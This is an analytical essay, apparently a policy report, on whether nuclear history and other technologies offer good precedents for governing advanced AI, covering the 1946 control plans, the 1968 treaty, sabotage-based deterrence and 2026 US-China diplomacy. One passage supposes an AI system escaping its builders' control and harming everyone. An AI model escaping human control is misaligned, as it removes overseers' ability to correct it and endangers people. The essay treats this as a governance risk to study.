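# Are nuclear power, biotechnology and other past technologies good precedents for governing advanced AI?

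## What would make an earlier technology a good precedent for AI?

Governments have had rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for only a few years, and there is little evidence yet about which ones work. People who propose new rules therefore draw on older technologies, such as genetic engineering, electricity, the internet, encryption and, particularly often, the atomic bomb and nuclear power. They usually argue that some institution brought a dangerous invention under control, that AI is dangerous in a similar way, and that a similar institution would control AI too.

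OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared AI to nuclear technology since at least June 2023, when he suggested in Abu Dhabi that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could oversee AI worldwide, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023). The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that they are not feeding weapons programmes. In February 2026 Altman again said that "the world may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July he had also named aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models alongside the IAEA, in a Financial Times article summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

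Diplomats also like the comparison. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, reminded the UN Security Council during its September 2025 debate on AI that nuclear weapons were the UN's central concern at its founding. But the same history can support a very different policy. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" at the top of its 32 recommendations. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted the aim as "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The atomic age can be used to argue for either international restraint or getting to AGI first, so AI's resemblance to nuclear technology is not enough to choose between them.

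Other heads of AI companies have chosen precedents from other industries. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an equivalent of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the government oversees. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the first day to block a model's release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared these two plans with Altman's and found that the three men agreed on most of the diagnosis, including outside testing before release, but disagreed on whether government should have the final say. Each has picked a precedent in which the final say already belongs to the kind of body he prefers, which suggests that he settled on his conclusion before choosing the precedent.

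Altman and President Trump both compared AI to the Industrial Revolution at the UN in September 2026. Altman warned the Security Council of "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray". A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Even if both men are right about the likeness, that would not settle any question about global rules.

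### Dual-use and general-purpose technology

A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Nuclear fission, for example, can generate electricity or destroy cities. In AI, the two uses can overlap even more closely. In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Hassabis said he worries that systems built to find cures could find toxins instead.

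The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). Industries across most of the economy use such a technology, it can keep improving for a long time, and it makes further inventions possible, because each improvement raises the return on research in the industries that use it. They called this last property "innovational complementarity". For example, cheap transistors made it worthwhile to redesign the hearing aid, and demand for better hearing aids then created demand for better transistors.

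The labels "general-purpose" and "dual-use" are easy to confuse. Hassabis ran them together when he asked, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), "How do you stop bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends?" Almost any general-purpose technology is dual-use, since criminals and armies can use it too, but a dual-use technology need not be general-purpose, as nuclear technology shows.

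| Technology | Use across the economy | Room to improve | Further inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | One use, and only states have it | Large until the 1960s, small since | Few |
| Nuclear power | One main product, electricity | Slow improvement | Some, such as isotopes for medicine |
| Biotechnology | Medicine, farming, some chemistry, forensics | Large: reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and under $1,000 twenty years later | Many, nearly all concerning living things |
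| AI | Office work, software, science, media, the military | Large, with no plateau yet | Many, in fields far from computing |

The nuclear power row is the most likely to mislead. Electricity is a textbook general-purpose technology, but reactors are only one way to generate it, and a factory runs the same on electricity from uranium or gas. Nuclear weapons did improve very fast for a while. The largest explosion grew from about 15 kilotons at Hiroshima to about 50 megatons in a 1961 Soviet test, after which military planners had little use for bigger ones. Biotechnology does much better on the second and third criteria but falls short on the first, because an insurance office or a shipping line has little use for gene editing.

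AI fits all three criteria, though it has a shorter record than Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's own examples. The steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor each had decades of evidence behind them before anyone called them general-purpose technologies. Still, the trend is clear. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes how AI is already reshaping accounting, law, education, translation, advertising and software engineering. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, illustrates the third criterion. It sped up biomedical research in laboratories that had no part in building it, and it won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

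Whether a technology is general purpose matters for governance because the burden of a restriction depends on how many people it affects. A ban on private plutonium inconveniences almost nobody, while a comparable ban on AI would affect most offices. In *AI and the A-bomb*, a 2024 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero put "general purpose" first in their list of what only AI has, and they think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. This is a serious objection to copying nuclear rules wholesale, but it shows only that a broad control would be far more burdensome for AI, not that every nuclear control would fail.

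Proposals to control AI mostly concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called model weights, until its answers improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations or chips. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, but copying its weights takes almost none.

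The frontier keeps moving. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that a standards body define it by scores on a set of tests and update the thresholds regularly. A model could then lose its frontier status just because others had overtaken it.

### How an argument from precedent works

The basic argument from precedent is that a control worked on an older technology, AI resembles that technology, and so the control would work on AI. The resemblance is the weak point, because any two important technologies are alike in dozens of ways, most of which had nothing to do with why the control worked.

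In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha sets two requirements for arguing by analogy. The person making the argument must state how the features they cite are connected to the outcome in the old case, and must have some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new one. If the new case lacks a feature that was responsible for the old outcome, the argument fails, however many other similarities remain. Judging a precedent for AI governance therefore requires identifying what caused the earlier outcome and checking whether AI shares it.

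Counting similarities is not enough to show whether a technology is a good precedent for AI. Klyman and Piliero's chart lists ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten features that only AI has. Some of the entries surely affect whether governments could control AI, and others, such as AI's ability to "resemble human intelligence", may have very little to do with it. The chart is a useful start, but somebody still has to explain which entries mattered in the nuclear case and how.

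Brokers obey FINRA, a private body, because American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) backs its rules. According to Fortune (2026), no other federal agency has a law that expressly lets it delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies of this kind and supervise them. We can therefore test FINRA as a precedent by checking whether AI companies would be under similar legal compulsion. Hassabis proposes that they should at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that passing the review should later become a condition of selling in the United States. FINRA's record is no evidence that companies would comply during the voluntary stage, because the law would not require them to. The precedent would start to count once the review became compulsory, provided that Congress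 had given some agency the necessary power over AI.

The American swine flu programme of 1976 is a clear example of officials relying on a poor precedent. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May discuss it in *Thinking in Time* (1986), their book on how officials use history. In February 1976 a young army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu. Health officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, many of them young and healthy, and which scientists believed a related virus had caused. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The feared pandemic never arrived, and the programme stopped in December after reports of a paralysing nerve disorder among some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated.

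The situation did resemble 1918, but 1918 was a catastrophe because a deadly virus passed easily from person to person around the world, and nobody had found the new virus spreading beyond a single army camp. Some precaution made sense, because vaccine takes months to produce. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread, an option at least one adviser raised. Neustadt and May's simple remedy is to list the likenesses and differences before asking what to do, and to separate what is known from what is unclear and what people presume.

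Leaders often skip this step, and not always because they are rushed. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how American officials decided in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. It finds that the Korean War influenced them more than any other precedent, that they tended to match cases on surface features, and that they kept to the match even after a colleague pointed out differences. George Ball, a senior diplomat, argued that the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was the closer case. His colleagues had ready explanations of how America differed from France, but they examined the comparison with Korea much less closely.

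Different technologies can serve as precedents for different questions about AI. Makrehchi uses nuclear technology to think about AI's catastrophic risks, the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects, and the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone for how it spreads. This is sensible because each comparison then has to hold for only one question, but we still need evidence that it does.

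### What scholars have got from the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or strategy, and sorts them into four problem areas.

One group of works looks at the early development of a transformative technology, when scientists foresaw the atomic bomb and had to decide how to respond. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep fission research secret. Katja Grace, who studied the episode for its bearing on AI, judged his success limited or ambiguous. A second group deals with strategy between rival states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could attack the computing infrastructure it would need. Stafford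 and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that investment in safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages the racers to deploy immature systems sooner.

Hatz's third area is international institutions and agreements. Authors often propose the IAEA as a model and often criticize it as one, and most stress how much nuclear technology and AI differ. The fourth area is safety regulation within a single country, where researchers look at nuclear power stations and often aviation. They borrow liability rules, systems for reporting accidents and near-misses, and the principle that a developer must show that a risk is below a set threshold. Hatz finds this last group quite optimistic.

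Her main conclusion is that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear technology often attack a claim that writers who draw the comparison do not make. Few of these writers want to copy a nuclear institution. They use the comparison in three other ways, and in her view none of them requires a close likeness. First, the nuclear literature supplies concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability, that help people describe a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the earlier nuclear one. Second, it provides warnings about what will not work. Third, it widens the range of options that people will discuss. A proposal to put the dangerous parts of AI under international ownership is harder to dismiss as fantasy because serious officials proposed the same for atomic energy in the 1940s.

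This correction seems right for concepts and options. A concept can be useful wherever it came from, and the claim about options has some support from outside the nuclear literature. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop where 12 business leaders, former politicians and policy experts read histories of earlier general-purpose technologies, then imagined routes to a good future with AI. The organisers thought the histories had helped participants imagine more possibilities while staying realistic, but they had no comparison group and suggest formally testing the benefit next time.

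Hatz reports a warning that the philosopher Toby Ord draws from the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies obtained secrets despite the project's security. Ord concludes that an AI developer should not count on secrecy to keep its rivals far behind and so put off safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system. The argument is good, but it works only if a determined rival with access to insiders would defeat secrecy now, as it did then. A warning that some nuclear success would not be repeated with AI depends just as much on knowing what caused the success. Hatz is right that a difference between two technologies can be instructive, but it has to be a difference in something that affected the outcome.

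Her sample also limits what the review can show. She left out works that discuss the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no explicit recommendation for AI. Those criteria are reasonable for a review of lessons, but they favour authors who had already decided that nuclear history was worth studying. The 43 papers show how people use the comparison, but they can't show whether using it improves policy. A deeper difficulty, which several of the authors acknowledge, is that the nuclear age happened once and nobody can rerun it with one cause removed.

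### Six tests

To judge whether a cause carries over to AI, it helps to know how AI differs from earlier technologies. Hatz lists the differences that authors most often name: AI is software, it changes very fast, private companies lead it, outsiders find it hard to monitor, and there is no agreement about its danger like the agreement about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and arrives at an overlapping list. He concludes that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit an AI system that poses serious risks, takes large resources to acquire and has physical parts that someone can monitor. If the system is dangerous but easy to get, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide.

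Five of the tests below restate factors from those lists as questions that apply to any technology. The sixth, about the cost of repeating a harmful act, is in neither list.

1. Does the technology depend on a scarce physical input? Material that is rare or hard to make passes through few hands, and an authority that watches those hands can count it and withhold it. Tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey, can also slow the spread of a technology, but no inspector can put it under seal.

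2. Can an outsider see the difference between forbidden and permitted use? The term for this is distinguishability. Where the two uses look alike, an agreement has to forbid both, or take the parties at their word, or let inspectors in so deep that they learn secrets the owner has good reason to keep.

3. Who builds the technology, and for whose profit? A government that owns the laboratories can close them by order. Private companies have investors and lobbyists, and some can move abroad. They also have insurers and can face lawsuits, which gives the law a hold on them that it rarely has on a weapons programme.

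4. How fast does the technology change compared with the rules? Treaties take years to negotiate and longer to amend. A rule that names a particular machine or method loses its force once engineers find another way to the same result.

5. Do the people who must keep the rules believe in the danger? Restraint costs something, and a country or company that doubts the danger will suspect that its rivals' warnings are meant to hold it back. The belief also has to be shared. Two governments that fear different things may want incompatible rules.

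6. What does each further harmful act cost? Economists call the cost of one more unit of something its marginal cost. The first attack of some kind may take a skilled person months, and what matters here is the price of the second and the thousandth. If every attack needs the same months of skilled work, the number of skilled people willing to do harm sets a ceiling on the damage, and an arrest lowers it. If repetition is nearly free, one person can do the work of thousands.

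## Why was international control of the atom rejected in 1946 and non-proliferation accepted in 1968?

In 1946 the United States proposed that a United Nations body take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1968 the same two governments sponsored a treaty to stop the bomb from spreading to other countries, and nearly every country has since joined it. People who want an international agreement on AI cite the first episode as a warning and the second as a model. But the 1946 plan required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union to stop trying to build one, whereas the 1968 treaty let both countries keep their bombs.

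### Secrecy bought little time

Physicists were the first to try to control the bomb, by keeping their findings secret. In 1933 Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases neutrons that set off more, and he assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists split uranium in late 1938, he asked colleagues in America and France to hold back their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and physicists everywhere learned from its work that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, so a chain reaction might work. American journals began to withhold such papers only in 1940.

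Katja Grace's 2015 case study is rightly cautious about how much Szilard's secrecy achieved, because the evidence is mixed. Szilard and Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite could slow neutrons enough to sustain a reaction, and they did not publish the result. German physicists tested impure graphite, thought it useless and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since Germany never put much money into a bomb. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American fission researchers had stopped publishing, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

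The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, had much stronger security, with fences, censored mail and workers who knew only their own part of the job. But Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at its Los Alamos laboratory, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Toby Ord draws on this history to advise AI developers not to count on secrecy for a long lead.

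If anything, theft should help a rival more in AI than it did with the atomic bomb. Soviet engineers with a stolen design still had to find uranium and build reactors, which took years. Stolen model weights are the finished product, and a thief with enough chips can run them the same day. But a stolen model goes out of date quickly, and it does not give the thief the staff or computers to train the next one.

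Some American officials had expected secrecy to fail. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the country's wartime science, advised that other nations could catch up within about four years (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). They wanted to share the basic science with all countries and send in international inspectors, because they thought too much secrecy could start an arms race. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the project, but neither did. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, which surprised most American planners.

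### What the Atomic Development Authority would have owned

By March 1946 the State Department had a detailed plan for international control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal chaired the work, but consultants including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos, wrote most of it.

The consultants first considered letting countries run their own atomic industries while inspectors looked for cheating, and decided that this would not be enough. Whether a country wants reactors or bombs, it has to mine uranium, refine it, and enrich it or make plutonium, and the steps differ only near the end. Inspectors at legal plants would therefore have to guess what the owners intended. They would also have to be as good as the engineers they were checking, and the consultants doubted that able scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen. Even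 if the inspectors never missed anything, a government could throw them out and keep the plants.

So the consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. A UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run every uranium mine, refinery and plant that made bomb material, including the American plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would have its own reactors and laboratories, and would research weapons so that no country could get ahead of it. Countries could still have power stations, which the Authority would fuel, license and inspect.

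This was a clever solution to the problem of telling peaceful from military work. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else who mined it would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants across countries in a "strategic balance", in case a government seized those on its territory. A seizure would alert everyone and leave the other powers with plants of their own.

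The plan's consultants also believed, mistakenly, that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that it would work in a power station but not in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is impossible, though experts at the time thought it could be done. Much of the freedom the plan left to individual countries depended on this error. Controls for AI that depend on a technical safeguard researchers have not yet perfected carry a similar risk.

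### What Baruch changed, and why the Soviet Union refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the UN, and Baruch rewrote it before presenting it. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan of his own.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns them | Private industry runs them, under licence or inspection | Stay in national hands |
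| American bombs | Pass to the Authority in stages | Go last, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment for cheating | Left open | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Each country's own courts |
| Security Council veto | Left open | None on atomic matters | Stays |

Baruch's version would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to a survey before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned where the Soviet uranium and factories were and then walked away. The Soviet Union would also have lost its formal veto in a UN where America's friends had most of the votes. And it would have had to stop its own bomb programme, already under way, while American scientists still knew how to build a bomb. Gromyko's plan reversed the risk, since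 America would have destroyed all its bombs within three months and relied on Soviet courts to punish Soviet cheating.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to go first, and no treaty wording could have hidden that. The delegates spent much of their time arguing about the veto, but the veto probably did not matter, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was war. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

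The original plan would have been easier to accept without Baruch's changes, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own. The United States and the Soviet Union had clashing interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, both were negotiating largely for propaganda.

They draw nine lessons from these years. Radical ideas can become official policy when a technology frightens people and ordinary politics seems to have failed. Supporters of such an idea will have very different motives, and it may need some hard-headed ones. Secretary of State James Byrnes, for example, was a hawk who took up a cooperative plan only after he found that the bomb was not helping him bargain with the Soviets. Scientists and public opinion have real influence, worries about secrecy get in the way, and governments mostly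 improvise. Baruch, for instance, may have altered the plan partly so as not to look like a "messenger boy" for its authors. Finally, a workable scheme is hard to agree on, and even trying for one is risky, because a country may give away secrets or time to a rival that is only pretending to cooperate.

Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that these lessons come from a single case, which one large shock could have sent another way. They advise studying how officials formed their beliefs and made their choices, rather than treating the outcome as the main evidence. Their advice is sound, and it counts against the claim that the failure in 1946 proves international control of AI is impossible. It also weakens the hopeful lessons, because Washington took up a radical plan just after a world war and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has so far produced nothing that frightens people in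 the same way.

The problem of who goes first also applies to AI. The leading country would have to slow down before it could be sure that its rivals had done so, and a country that is behind would have to accept inspection while the leader kept its advantage. The failure to solve this problem for nuclear weapons had serious consequences. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, and by 1964 Britain, France and China had tested bombs too.

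### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less of the countries that already had the bomb. Any country that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 counted as a nuclear-weapon state, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Those that joined promised not to help other countries get the bomb, and the other members promised not to build or acquire it and to accept the IAEA's inspections, called safeguards. In return, they got a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

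Washington and Moscow gave up almost nothing they wanted by agreeing to the 1968 treaty. Neither wanted new nuclear powers, and the Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. Once the Americans had dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, in which West Germans would have served, the two sides could agree fairly quickly. Countries without the bomb also had reasons to sign, since the treaty gave them some assurance that their neighbours would not build one, and many already had a superpower's protection.

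In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the five above (with Russia in place of the Soviet Union), India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart before it joined.

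Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but the treaty is not the only reason. Kennedy was giving a warning, and warnings tend to overestimate. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they began weapons work, which it could do because both depended on American protection. Bomb material is also difficult to make. And a government that doesn't want a bomb loses little by promising not to build one, so the treaty's long list of members partly reflects how many countries never wanted one. The treaty did clearly make a secret weapons programme a breach of a promise, which gave other countries a reason to act together.

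An AI version of the bargain would let a few countries build frontier models and give everyone else access to the benefits. It would face two difficulties that the nuclear treaty did not. First, a country that gave up the bomb in 1968 could still have a full nuclear power industry, whereas a country that gave up building frontier models might be giving up much of the AI industry. Second, some of the strongest AI developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, and a treaty against spreading a technology will not work while one of its main owners is giving it away. In 1968 the two countries with by far the most nuclear weapons both wanted to stop the spread. China denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly, and neither China nor France joined until 1992, but neither published its bomb designs.

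### Did agreement depend on mutual vulnerability?

In a 2025 paper for RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue instead that the superpowers needed to be vulnerable to each other before they could agree. In 1946 only America had the bomb, so it saw little need to make concessions, and the Soviet Union would not accept permanent inferiority. By the 1960s each could destroy the other within an hour, and neither could end that vulnerability by building more weapons.

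The dates fit the argument fairly well. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, and within a year they had set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. But the agreements of 1972 are better evidence than the 1968 treaty, because two rivals who felt safe from each other might still have wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. In 1972 the superpowers capped their own missile forces and strictly limited missile defences, so each deliberately left itself open to attack.

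Vulnerability alone is not enough to make countries accept limits on their weapons. China has more than 600 warheads, enough to devastate the United States, but it still has little reason to accept limits while America and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

AI could endanger a country in two ways. A rival could use a powerful system against it, as with a bomb, or a system could escape its builders' control and harm everyone, including the country that made it. The second danger has no close nuclear equivalent. It should make agreement easier, because even the country that won the race would be exposed to it, but only if governments believe the danger is real. If they think mainly about what a rival might do, the leading country will see its lead as protection, much as America did in 1946.

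Even a balance of AI power between equals might not last. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to strike back after any attack, more weapons add little, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limits in 1972. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau of this kind, and nobody has yet said how much AI would be enough.

### Deterrence by sabotage

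*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the theory of deterrence to AI without waiting for a treaty, under the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It argues that a country about to build an AI far more capable than people could either dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and that the rivals would sabotage the project because they could not tolerate either outcome. They could begin with spying, move on to hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then openly attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Since every government can foresee this, none should try to build such a system. In the paper's view, the leading AI powers are already in this position. It recommends that governments spell out the steps in advance and build data centres away from cities.

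Sabotaging an AI project would work differently from mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an act that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to come before the feared event, based on a guess about what a training run will produce. AI also improves by degrees, partly through better methods that a small team can work out in private. A government could easily attack before there was a real threat, or fail to notice one in time to stop it.

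Deterrence by sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence, which is stable because some weapons, mainly those on submarines, would survive a first strike. Sabotage works as a deterrent only while the data centres would not survive an attack. Each side therefore has a reason to bury its data centres, scatter them or keep spare copies of the weights elsewhere, and whichever side manages this first is free to go ahead with developing its AI.

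The history of enforcement by military force is not encouraging either. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre today would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, so a threat to launch one is hard to believe.

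Some of the argument still holds. Even without certainty, a fair chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars might make a government more careful. Cyberattacks are also much more plausible than bombing. The Stuxnet cyberattack wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But it only delayed the programme, and a country has a reason to hurry if its rivals can delay its work but not stop it.

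### The Manhattan Project as a model

The same history can also be used to argue for racing. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", a few months after a congressional commission had recommended a similar programme. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting American AI policy. She says writers have not examined three parts of the comparison closely enough: the Manhattan Project framing, safety, and who gives the orders. In her view the US government needs space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a race leaves little of either.

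The original Manhattan Project gives her argument some support. It had a clear end point, a working bomb, and AI has none. Its founders also wanted to beat Germany, whose programme never got far. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left in late 1944 on learning that there was no German bomb to fear. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, which shows that a race can outlast the reason for starting it. The United States gained a monopoly that lasted four years.

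Supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI can fairly reply that the original reached its goal in under four years, and that a state programme might protect its secrets better than several competing companies do. But the government would have to take over or direct an existing industry, whereas in 1942 it could create the field from nothing and own it.

Gibbons does find the nuclear comparison useful on one point, because in both cases a great deal depends on one person's judgement. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might harm millions of people. That harm would come later and less directly, when other people misused the model. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more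 than one person to agree to a launch.

Requiring a second person's consent may be the easiest nuclear lesson to apply to AI, because it needs no inspectors and no cooperation from a rival country. The usual defence of sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is that a president under attack may have only minutes to decide. A company releasing a model has weeks or months, so the case for leaving that decision to one person is much weaker.

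### Where nuclear and AI diplomacy stood in late 2026

Nuclear arms control is itself in poor shape. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without agreement because of a dispute over Iran. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that single regional disputes also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail. The treaty remains in force, but *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes how, six months after the May conference, its members were still split over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the 1968 bargain.

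On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on reducing arsenals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's long-standing condition that America and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted.

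The United States and China had meanwhile set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits during Xi's visit to Washington in September, and agreed to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

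Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, immediately set a limit, saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The closest nuclear precedent for this is the 1963 hotline, which also required neither side to give anything up. The hotline was useful, but it did not by itself bring about the more ambitious agreements that followed. The lack of a definition of "incident" matters because a government that has just had an embarrassing accident with an AI system can decide that it doesn't count as one. By contrast, the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to prevent dangerous encounters at sea listed the manoeuvres that captains had to avoid.

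On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. His account, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention any exchange of testing methods.

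The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, but warned at the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation. By the end of November, neither government had explained how the military promise would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

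If Bessent's account is right, the promise goes further than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new promise would still be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice.

Bessent also said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Both governments now say that AI is dangerous, but Washington still treats its lead as the main protection, as it did with the bomb in 1946. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the issues left to settle are mostly about tariffs.

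## Can AI chips be controlled as uranium is?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted partly because inspectors can measure the material needed for a bomb. Even a government that hides its intentions needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build one. Many proposals for controlling AI treat advanced chips as the equivalent of this material, and the United States has restricted China's access to them since October 2022.

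### Why bomb material is hard to get

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs, which is too little for an explosion. Weapons programmes usually raise that share to about 90% by separating atoms that differ in weight by little more than 1%. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Either route requires industrial plants that few countries have.

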